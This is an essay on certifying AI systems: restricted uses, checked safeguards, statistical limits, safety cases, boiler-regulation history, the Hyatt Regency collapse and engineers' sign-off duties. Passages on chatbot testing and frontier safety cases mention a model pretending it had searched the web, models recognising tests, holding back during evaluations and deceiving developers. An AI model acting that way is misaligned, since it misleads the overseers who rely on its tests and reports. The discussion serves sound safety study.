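### Narrower uses, checked parts and measured limits

Engineers who think trained models can meet a standard have several replies, and most of them start by claiming less.

A developer can make a model easier to test by restricting its permitted use. A fall detector approved only for adults who walk unaided, in rooms of a certain size, has to handle a much smaller range of situations than one approved for everybody, and a tester can sample that range properly. Waymo similarly limits its cars to urban roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). But the restriction has to hold in practice, so something must detect when the product has left its permitted conditions and make it stop or call for help. The approach suits general-purpose chatbots badly because people buy them for their breadth.

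Another reply is to surround the model with parts that engineers can check in the usual way. Suppose a model recommends a dose for an infusion pump. A short conventional program can block any dose above a fixed maximum, and that program can meet a standard like DO-178C in full, with a specification, a trace and tests. The guarantee covers only what the checked part controls, so the pump will never exceed the maximum but could still give a frail patient too much. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies a version of this idea to neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. It also cites a review of certification methods which found that no single method, including mathematical proof, monitoring during use and restrictions on the system's structure, was enough at every level of risk.

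For a system that sends emails or edits files, ordinary access controls can serve the same purpose as the dose limit. If the controls are sound, a model without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however badly it behaves. Filters that look for harmful text help less, since many are also trained models and are open to the same objection.

A standard can also set a limit on measured behaviour, as UN Regulation No. 152 does for emergency braking. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes statistical certification for AI in general. A rule might require a tumour detector to miss fewer than 2% of tumours, with 95% confidence, on scans from hospitals that played no part in its training. Checking this doesn't require tracing anything inside the model, but the standard must define the failure, the population and the test conditions precisely enough for two laboratories to reach the same verdict.

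For chatbots, Williams and colleagues made test conditions more realistic by taking the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting how often it misbehaved. The model classified these simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. In 13 comparisons where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while a standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The developer forecasts a rate before release and measures it afterwards, so an outsider who saw both numbers could check the forecast.

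The forecasts aren't yet accurate enough to justify a sign-off on their own. One misbehaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, was 21 times more common than predicted. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix. Rare catastrophic failures are harder to forecast because a simulation may not contain any. If one occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Measured limits therefore work best for survivable failures that happen often enough to count.

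### A short safety case

None of these replies is complete, so engineers often combine them in a safety case, the kind UL 4600 requires. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The engineer starts by claiming that the system is safe for a stated use, lists the hazards, and breaks the claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each of them directly.

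Take the hospital that uses another company's general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes. One hazard is that a summary leaves out a drug allergy and a doctor prescribes the drug. The numbers here are invented, but the hospital might argue as follows:

1. **Main claim.** The system is safe enough to summarise notes for doctors who can also open the full record.
2. **The model rarely omits an allergy.** Clinicians checked summaries of 3,000 past notes that mentioned one, chosen at random, and found no omissions. The 95% upper bound is therefore 1 in 1,000.
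3. **A second safeguard catches omissions.** A conventional program copies the allergy field from the patient's record to the top of every summary. Engineers have traced and tested it.
4. **The evidence stays valid.** The supplier's contract forbids changes to the model without notice, and clinicians check a new sample every month.

If the hospital summarises 50,000 notes with allergies each year, the second claim alone can't rule out 50 omissions. The copying program seems to reduce the number of allergies doctors miss to almost zero, because the model and the program would both have to fail.

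The weakest step is the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in 2% of these notes, or 1,000 a year, a nurse typed the allergy into the text and nobody filled in the field. The program would then have nothing to copy, and the model would be the only protection. The 3,000 test notes would have included about 60 of this kind. Sixty trials without a failure give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, or 50 of the 1,000 notes. The hospital therefore still couldn't rule out 50 dangerous omissions a year, the same number as without the second safeguard.

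A reviewer who spotted this could ask for a test on 3,000 notes with the empty field, which would lower the bound to about one omission a year if the model passed. The hospital could also make staff fill in the field. Either improvement would come from writing the argument down, which is the best reason for having a safety case. A reviewer who looked only at the test results and the program's certificate would probably have approved the system.

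### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier developers want to use the same method to support a much broader claim, that a general-purpose model won't contribute to a catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out an "inability argument" for cyberattacks. The developer identifies what an attacker would need from the model, tests it on those tasks, and argues that a model which fails them can't add much to the danger. The argument no longer holds once a model passes the tests. It also depends on the model not holding back during the tests, so test awareness is a threat here too.

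Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that work of this kind uses the name "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. They mainly object that frontier developers tend to build the model first and then argue that it is safe to release because they couldn't find anything wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and testing is only one step among many. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. They also fault the cyber template for going directly from a claim of no risk to test results, with no argument for why those results are enough.

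Their example starts from the goal that a frontier model "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They consider two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers, and call for controls on each during development, at release and afterwards. For the weapons hazard, a developer might consider what the training data contain, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. This is a better structure than a single round of tests before release. However, much of the evidence would still come from testing the model's behaviour, and that evidence may be unreliable if the model is deceptive.

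Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks that asking developers to argue that a system is safe makes them reason worse, and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start, including evidence against the design. A developer with a release date will still be tempted to find no fault, so someone with no stake in the outcome also needs to review the case.

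In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This would partly address the complaint that safety cases are written at the end. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

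Outsiders also need to know that the system a developer tested is the one they are using. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that they currently can't confirm this, or that the published record of the tests is complete. Some software makers already deal with the first problem by publishing a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Outside reviewers have begun to examine developers' risk reports, but they too depend on what the developer shows them.

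Even a complete and honest case leaves some risk, and someone has to accept it. UK safety law asks for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that this test becomes awkward when the possible harm is human extinction, since even a tiny probability multiplied by an effectively infinite loss would justify almost any cost. The hospital can compare one missed allergy a year with the number its doctors already miss and decide whether that is tolerable. A frontier developer has no comparable record of catastrophes, and most of the people exposed to the risk have no part in the decision.

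## Whether to make standards binding before the science is settled

The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. Legislators who wait for finished standards, or for a full explanation of why trained models behave as they do, may wait years while companies keep releasing products. But if they act early, they may force every company to follow a rule that turns out to be useless or harmful.

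The argument for acting early has four premises:

1. Avoidable engineering errors cause much of the harm from AI.
2. Competent practitioners already agree on some practices that would prevent those errors.
3. Writing these practices down and enforcing them changes what engineers do.
4. The benefit is greater than the cost of freezing practice in its current state.

All four have to hold for the same rule, so testing them on particular rules is more useful than testing them on standards in general.

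### Avoidable errors

In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to detect the disease or predict which patients would become seriously ill. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) was a running review of this work. Its final update, from 2022, covered 606 models that predicted the course or risk of the disease, counting each later test of an existing model separately. The reviewers rated 545 of them, or 90%, at high risk of bias, meaning the models would probably do worse in practice than their developers reported.

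Most of the faults were elementary. Two-thirds of the models relied on too few patients. The median new model was built from the records of 414 people, 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. A complicated model fitted to so few cases tends to learn the quirks of those particular people. For 96 models, the developers reported no proper validation, even on their own data. A quarter of the 606 models had no serious fault except in the statistical analysis, which the developers could have done better with the same data.

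In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma cites another review, which examined 62 models that read chest X-rays and CT scans and found none fit for clinical use. Sixteen of the 62 papers used X-rays from children aged one to five as the comparison group for Covid patients, who were mostly adults. A model can score well on such data by telling adults from children.

Some teams avoided these errors. In April 2020, Wynants and colleagues recommended none of the 66 models they had found, but by the final update they had identified eight that performed adequately in sound studies. Those eight suggest that the errors were avoidable, even in an emergency.

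The reviews are weaker evidence that the errors did much harm. Only about two in five of the new models existed in a form that a doctor could use, such as a web calculator, and many may never have influenced anyone's treatment. Sharma, a law professor, argues that bad engineering hurt patients, and cites a scan-reading system that its developers built, tested and deployed within four weeks. It was soon screening 1,300 patients a day in 16 hospitals, which shows that a hasty design can reach many people but not that it injured them.

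The reviews also cover research from the start of a pandemic, so they can't show how often developers make the same mistakes in 2026. Most of the models reviewed had one narrow task. A general-purpose model can misbehave in ways that no guidance covered, so the claim about avoidable errors is less convincing for frontier models.

Some older software accidents left no doubt about the harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies such accidents, describes those involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in a paper from the early 1990s, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The machine's designers left out the hardware interlocks that were standard on such machines and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware safety devices. The design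 violated an existing engineering principle that no single failure, such as one software error, should be able to cause an accident.

### What practitioners already agree on

Specialists in medical prediction had also agreed on a good deal before the pandemic. TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline, lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, including how they handled missing data, who the patients were and how well the model performed. Wynants and colleagues urged developers to follow it, to calculate in advance how many patients they needed, and to test each model on patients from elsewhere.

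Testing on new patients matters because a model usually scores better when its developers test it. Researchers often measure performance by the C index, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the outcome, such as death, than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among the studies at low risk of bias, new models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 when their developers tested them. When other researchers tested existing models on new patients, the scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. The two groups contained different models, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much developers' tests overstate performance, but a hospital choosing a model would want to see how it scored when other researchers tested it on new patients.

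A regulator could have required such a test in 2020 without waiting for new science. But the guidance was voluntary, and most developers fell short of it. This is the best evidence in the reviews for making some standards binding.

People agree much less on questions of value. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI and had converged on ideas such as fairness and preventing harm. He argues that this hides deep disagreement, because people who endorse "fairness" can mean incompatible things by it. Medicine has review committees, precedents and disciplinary bodies that turn its principles into practice, while AI development had no proven equivalent at the time.

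COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows this conflict in practice. Sharma writes that similar shares of the Black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend. Yet Black defendants who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score.

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a designer can't make an imperfect prediction tool equally accurate for both by every measure. Suppose that 50 of 100 people reoffend in the first group and 20 of 100 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 who would not have reoffended.

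A standard that required "fairness" without specifying a measure would leave that choice to each developer, but if it specified one, a technical committee would be settling a political dispute. Practitioners agree far more on how to test a model than on which results are acceptable, so a binding rule can rely on professional consensus only for its test methods.

### Exploding boilers

Whether enforcement changes what engineers do is partly a historical question, and Leveson uses the steam boiler as a precedent for software. High-pressure steam engines, which James Watt had opposed as too dangerous, spread after his patent expired in 1800. The US Commissioner of Patents later estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people.

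Engineers first added safety devices to steam boilers. A valve released steam when the pressure rose too high, and a lead plug was supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. But the number of explosions continued to rise. Engineers didn't yet understand what happened inside a boiler. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but many were poorly trained and had a financial reason to override the devices.

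Legislators in Britain and the United States then tried liability laws, which required compensation for the families of passengers killed through neglect. These laws set no criteria for inspecting boilers and no qualifications for engineers, and they failed to reduce the number of explosions. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law that required regular inspections, pressure tests and licences for steamboat engineers, and steamboat accidents fell. The law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to explode.

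The contrast between steamboats and factories is good evidence that enforced rules can change conduct. Americans used similar technology in both during the same decades, and Leveson reports the improvement where the rules applied. The two differ in other ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a specific, inspected requirement can work where a general duty to pay for harm has failed.

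Congress acted before engineers had a full theory of boilers, which came well after the middle of the century, but it had some research to draw on. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had spent six years studying boiler explosions, funded by the first federal grant for technological research. Its experiments disproved several popular theories and produced design guidelines. The 1852 law also relied on a simple physical test, in which inspectors pumped water into a boiler to one and a half times its working pressure. A boiler that held could be expected to hold at lower pressures, but tests of a trained model don't extend to untested cases in this way.

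Rules for factory boilers in the United States came much later. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules two years later. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first boiler code, which states and cities then adopted as law.

By then engineers knew a great deal. They could calculate the pressure a boiler's cylindrical shell would stand, and the code set the limit with a formula:

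P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

P is the highest permitted pressure, S the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's, R the inside radius and F a safety factor of five. For half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80% as strong as the plate, and a radius of 36 inches, the limit is about 122 pounds per square inch. The safety factor allowed for flaws and wear that the calculation left out.

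The ASME code is therefore a poor precedent for regulating before the science is settled. The 1852 law is a better one, and it suggests that legislators need a test that reliably exposes bad designs more than they need a complete theory. A trial on new patients comes reasonably close to such a test for a model that predicts deaths in hospital, but nobody has one for the claim that a frontier model will never help cause a catastrophe.

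The delay over factory boilers led to deaths. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, where inspection was well established, and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. The comparison doesn't adjust for the number of boilers in use, but that is unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference.

### What early rules can cost

Opponents of early rules can cite the history of electricity. In the late nineteenth century Britain regulated high-voltage supply closely, and critics blamed the rules for high costs and slow adoption. Leveson cites an insulation requirement that was stricter than necessary. British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries, and that the Americans had accepted more accidents in exchange for faster growth. Both sides may have been right, in which case the early rules prevented some injuries but also delayed the spread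 of electric light.

Binding standards are especially likely to become outdated in AI because practice changes so fast. A developer may release several generations of models in the time it takes to write one European standard. A rule that prescribed a training method could be obsolete before it took effect. Building codes partly address this problem by letting officials approve an unforeseen design that meets a provision's purpose. A rule that specified the required evidence but left the method open would also become outdated more slowly, but it can still fail if the tests no longer suit newer models.

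A standard can also be wrong from the start. Leveson's example is a technique called N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail together is about 3 in a million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If one in ten of a version's failures coincides with a failure in another version, the chance is at least 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times higher. Experiments had cast doubt on the assumption of independence, yet government agencies had certified safety-critical systems based on their use of the technique.

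Sharma argues that AI is not too immature for standards, because no profession has complete ones and a minimum standard that forbids the worst practices is still worth having. This is a good reason not to wait for complete standards, and the Covid models show how much a modest minimum might have caught, but it is a poor answer to the complaint that a standard may be wrong. Requiring N-version programming, for example, would have made companies pay for several versions of their software and encouraged them to trust the result too much. A practice should therefore have evidence behind it before it becomes compulsory, even if most of the field already uses it.

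Even a sound standard can give false assurance. A buyer may take a certificate as proof that a product is safe, and a manufacturer may see no reason to do more than the standard requires. Sharma describes how some US state legislatures wrote medical guidelines into statutes. Patients then could not challenge the guidelines in court as substandard, even as medicine advanced. Legislators can avoid this by treating a standard as a minimum, so that meeting it is not a complete defence to a negligence claim. Companies would lose some of the certainty they want from a standard, which is a real drawback, but a complete defence would leave injured people without a remedy whenever the standard was out of date.

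The cost of compliance also falls unevenly. Suppose testing a diagnostic model at several hospitals costs €200,000. That is a fifth of the annual revenue of a company that earns €1 million, but almost nothing to one that earns €1 billion. Exempting small companies would be a bad solution, because a missed tumour does the same harm whoever made the software. A public body could instead collect scans from many hospitals, keep them secret so that nobody can train on them, and run any developer's model on them for a modest fee. Wynants and colleagues also wanted researchers to work together to validate models, though their aim was to see how performance varied between places.

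Large companies may welcome an expensive rule that keeps out competitors, and they are well placed to get one. Leveson warns that manufacturers sometimes dominate the drafting of standards, which can result in standards that have weak requirements or include a technique with more commercial than technical value. The risk is high in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies the rules would bind. But a committee that excluded those companies might write rules that nobody can follow.

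Sharma thinks that government lacks the expertise to write the standards and is prone to capture by the industry, and would instead license AI engineers and have them write the standards. But many of those engineers work for companies in that industry. Sharma's safeguards include putting members of the public on the licensing board, along with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers.

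Massachusetts had a more promising arrangement for boilers. Its board included one representative each for the manufacturers, the companies that used boilers, the insurers and the engineers who operated them. Insurers lost money when a boiler exploded, so they had a reason to resist weak rules, and they knew enough to recognise them. Hospitals and their insurers could do the same job on a committee for medical AI. An equivalent is harder to find for frontier models, because the worst losses could be too large for any insurer to cover.

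### Rules that could bind now

These objections apply least to requirements that make developers produce evidence but leave the choice of design to them. A regulator could require the maker of a diagnostic model to state which patients it is for, test it on such patients at hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and publish the number of cases and errors. This rule would have exposed flaws in many of the Covid models, and it would still make sense if developers abandoned every current training method. Nobody would have to agree on a pass mark, although the regulator could add one for a narrow task once it had enough results to compare.

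A rule requiring independent safeguards would also hold up well. Where one wrong output could kill someone, a mechanism that doesn't rely on the model should be able to prevent the harm, as interlocks do on a radiation machine. Leveson praises a Canadian nuclear plant whose shutdown software had only about 6,000 lines, few enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, and which had hardware devices to catch some of the software's errors. The equivalent British system had 100,000 lines and combined reactor control with shutdown, violating a long-standing principle that the two should be separate. Such a rule restricts design, but the principle behind it is much older than AI, and decades of accidents support it.

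Unsettled science is a reason to require companies to report serious failures and to have outsiders investigate the worst ones. The Franklin Institute studied boiler explosions, and its findings gave Congress safety rules it could enforce. A reporting duty is also unlikely to lock in the wrong practice, and the work it requires depends mostly on how many serious failures a company has. For frontier models, this duty and a duty to disclose test results are easier to justify than a fixed safety threshold, since nobody yet knows which test results would show that a model is safe.

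Specific training techniques and general duties to be "fair" or "trustworthy" make poor binding standards. The techniques are likely to go out of date, and the duties give an inspector nothing definite to check. If a legislature does write a method or a number into law, it should also set a date on which the rule lapses unless someone can show that it still works.

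## What a sign-off commits the signer to

Even a well-chosen rule needs someone to decide that a particular system meets it, and a signature on a form doesn't show that anyone has. The signer may not have understood the design, or may have approved it because refusing would have cost them their job. A sign-off is worth relying on only if it meets four conditions:

1. **Competence to judge.** The signer knows enough about this kind of system to recognise a bad one.
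2. **Access to the evidence.** The signer can see the design, the test results and the known faults, and has time to study them.
3. **Power to refuse.** The work can't go ahead without the signature, and nobody can punish the signer for withholding it.
4. **Consequences for a careless approval.** The signer stands to lose something that matters, such as a licence.

The last condition concerns carelessness rather than error. An engineer who checks a design properly can still miss a fault that nobody in the field knew about. If every such mistake ended a career, few sensible people would agree to sign off on a design.

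### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, opened in July 1980 with three walkways hanging from its lobby ceiling on steel rods. The fourth-floor walkway was directly above the second-floor one. On 17 July 1981, both fell onto a crowd, killing 114 people.

In the original design, each rod ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, with a nut supporting each walkway from below. If each walkway put a load P on the rod, the nut under the fourth-floor walkway carried P. The company making the steelwork found this hard to build and proposed two shorter rods, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor walkway and another from there to the second-floor one. The second-floor walkway then hung from the fourth-floor one, so the upper nut had to carry 2P. The load on the rod at the ceiling was 2P in both designs, which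 may be why the change looked harmless.

Even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code, according to *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), a report for the federal agency now called NIST. Doubling the load on the connection cut that to about 30%. As built, the walkways could hold little more than their own weight.

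A routine calculation would have revealed the problem, but nobody did it. According to Judge Smith (1988) in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Daniel Duncan, the engineer in direct charge of the project, intended the steel company to design the connection, while the steel company understood from the drawings that the engineers already had. When a technician asked about the change from one rod to two, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the relevant one or making sure that anyone else had. Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the appeal court upheld the decision.

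On paper, Gillum met all four conditions. He was a licensed structural engineer, his staff had the drawings, he could refuse to seal them, and he could lose his licence. But he had very little time. Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), writes that Gillum was responsible for about ten engineers, each supervising six or seven projects. Spread evenly over a 40-hour week, that is 40 minutes or less per project. Gillum ran the firm, so he could have taken on less work or had another engineer seal some of it, whereas the technician who had asked the right question couldn't stop the job.

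The engineers also had a second chance to check the design when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid the firm to review the whole lobby. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, but his firm checked only the roof steel and reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Under the Missouri law of the time, an engineer who sealed any drawing took responsibility for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming the rest. Gillum attached no such statement. The engineers argued that their profession customarily left such connections to steel companies, but Smith held that a custom can't override a statute. The board did not have to prove that the engineers' failures had killed anyone. They had breached their duty by the time the design went into the building, and could have lost their licences even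 if the walkways had never fallen. The board did have to show gross negligence, which meant "a conscious indifference to a professional duty", so an honest mistake would not have been enough.

### Accountability, liability and blame

Someone who is "responsible" for a harm may have to answer for it, have to pay for it, or deserve blame for it. These three kinds of responsibility often fall on different people, although writers on computing frequently treat responsibility and liability as the same thing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

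Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and may impose a penalty. This definition comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies his work to machine learning. Legal liability is a duty to compensate. Blame, in the philosophical account the paper uses, belongs to a person who caused harm by acting wrongly.

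After the Hyatt collapse, professional bodies disagreed about Gillum's share of the blame. The state commission in the licensing case found him grossly negligent. ASCE's conduct committee wanted to expel him, but its board found him only "vicariously responsible" and suspended him for three years. He had to answer to all of them anyway because his seal had already made him accountable. Compensation was a separate matter for the civil courts. In one case, Judge Dowd records, a jury awarded an injured woman $4 million, which the trial judge considered excessive. Some people suing engineers have since cited the Duncan case to argue that a seal in itself creates a duty to compensate, according to vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*.

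Two tests help decide whether an engineer approved a design carelessly. One is responsible charge, which concerns how closely the engineer was involved. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025) defines it as active engagement from conception to completion, with the engineer making the decisions or directing those who do. Reading finished drawings isn't enough. Ott Law's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects* describes an engineer who reviewed, corrected and sealed an architect's plans without having supervised the earlier work. In 2003 the Missouri board sought to discipline him, although nobody claimed the final plans were substandard.

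The standard of care measures the quality of an engineer's work against that of others in the same discipline, in a similar place and similar circumstances. Robertson and Wisniewski (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence: Best Practices for Design Professionals*, stress that a court applies the norms from when the work was done, so someone judging a 2024 design in 2027 must ask what competent engineers did in 2024. That is hard to establish for AI because normal practice can change within a year. They also expect that failing to use the best available tools, including AI, may one day breach the standard, so avoiding AI won't necessarily protect an engineer.

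### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The contractor and the architect had also stamped the steel company's drawings for the Hyatt. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, called this kind of situation the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action directly led to the harm is often not the one who made the important decision. The problem is worse in software because several teams write it, it depends on other companies' software, and it may run on faulty hardware.

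Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning increases the number of people involved. One group defines the task, others choose the data, train the model and select the best version, and another monitors it in use. Many developers also start from another company's general-purpose model, and that company may not have said clearly what the model is suitable for. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through these stages as a solvable technical problem, but it requires somebody to keep records.

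An organisation can appear to solve the problem by naming one person who answers for everything. If that person has no real control, they become a "moral crumple zone" (Elish, *Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the people who designed and managed it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

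Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. The operators' actions did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room and let a known fault persist for weeks. Unlike Gillum, the operators couldn't have got the missing information by asking their own staff.

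People who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, can end up in the same position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who must approve or reject 300 proposals a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book treats a long run of approvals at that pace as evidence that the oversight has failed, and proposes correcting the agent's reasoning earlier instead of relying on a tired reviewer to catch its errors. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's reviewer and the organisation the agent works for.

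### A hospital triage assistant

An invented example shows how these problems affect a sign-off. A nurse in an emergency department types in a patient's symptoms and vital signs, and an AI assistant suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. A small company built the assistant on another firm's general-purpose model. Each party knows and controls something different:

| Party | Knows | Can change | Could honestly sign |
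|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | How it trained the model and how the model did in general tests | The model | That its published test results are accurate for this version |
| Triage company | The assistant's instructions and its results on past patients | The assistant, and which model it uses | That the assistant achieved stated results on stated groups of patients |
| Hospital | Its patients, its staffing and what happened to patients later | Whether, where and for whom staff use the assistant | That the assistant is acceptable for use in this department |
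| Nurse | The patient in the room | The urgency level for that patient | Their own assessment of that patient |

Suppose the triage company tested the assistant on the records of 400 patients who had needed urgent care, and the assistant wrongly rated eight of them, or 2%, as able to wait. Five of the eight were among the 50 patients over 80, who are more likely than younger people to have a heart attack without chest pain. The miss rate was 10% for the over-80s and a little under 1% for everyone else.

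The hospital serves a town with many retired people. It treats 4,000 urgent cases a year, half of them in patients over 80. It expects the assistant to underrate 80 of the 4,000 cases, based on the 2% figure in the sales brochure. If the rates for each age group hold, the true number will be about 217. Nobody has lied, but neither party can work out the real risk alone, because the triage company doesn't know who the hospital's patients are and the hospital has never seen the company's breakdown by age. The breakdown may also be wrong if the model company later replaces the model.

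Each party could sign for its own part of the system. North Carolina lets two or more engineers certify the same work if each states under the seal which part they cover, according to a training presentation from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). This is more honest than one signature from somebody who understands only part of the system, but it can leave nobody signing for the connections between the parts. The Hyatt walkways, for example, failed at a connection that two companies each thought the other had designed.

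Someone therefore has to sign for the whole, and the hospital is best placed to do it because only it can keep the assistant out of the department. To sign honestly, the hospital needs the results by age, a contractual right to advance notice of any change to the model, and someone on its staff who can interpret both. If it can't get these, it should refuse to sign. Whoever signs also accepts the errors they knew about. Cooper and colleagues warn that developers can excuse a harmful mistake as statistically unavoidable. But a hospital that approved a 10% miss rate for the over-80s has decided that those misses are tolerable, and it should have to explain why.

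The nurse should not sign off on the assistant. A nurse with enough time can assess the patient first and then compare the result with the assistant's suggestion. If the hospital cuts triage nurses because the assistant is fast, those who remain may only have time to click "accept", and they will be the obvious people to blame when a patient dies in the waiting room.

### Engineering work done by AI

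The triage company's engineers may have had AI write most of the assistant's software. Licensing boards have begun to address whether an engineer can be in responsible charge of work that AI produced, mainly with buildings and land surveys in mind.

Most guidance from engineering bodies treats AI as another tool. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concludes that existing rules are adequate because engineers must review the output and are responsible for anything they seal. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise relies on established principles such as competence and verification. NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, adopted a position in 2025 that also calls for independent checks before anyone uses the output. The Idaho Board of Professional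 Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shared the NCEES position with the state's engineers but noted that it was not part of Idaho law.

North Carolina's licensing board goes further in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). It expects engineers to verify the data they give to an AI program, supervise the work as it develops, and be able to reproduce the result without AI. An engineer can calculate the sag of a beam by hand, but nobody can reproduce a large trained model that way, so applying this rule literally would stop anyone from sealing one.

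NSPE applied its definition of responsible charge to "Engineer A", an environmental engineer whose mentor had retired. Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a contaminant and to produce plans for groundwater equipment. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in them. NSPE's ethics board decided that Engineer A had kept control of the report but had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It also found that uploading the client's data without permission was unethical.

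The board compared the AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor should set the limits of the task and challenge the answer. Chantell Cornett, a member of Arizona's licensing board, offers similar advice in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026): "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". The comparison is useful for a single drawing, but it no longer holds when AI produces far more work than any intern could.

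In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an AI "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people still choose the work and that several agents handle limited pieces of it at once.

These are research tasks, not sealed designs, but an engineer who used agents in the same way could soon have too much to check. Someone who receives the results of 20 three-hour tasks in a day is supervising 60 hours of work. Spending 15 minutes on each would take five hours, and a quick check is more likely to catch a wrong dimension than a missing safety feature. Gillum was in a similar position with his 60 or 70 projects. An engineer who wants to remain in responsible charge may have to use fewer agents than are available.

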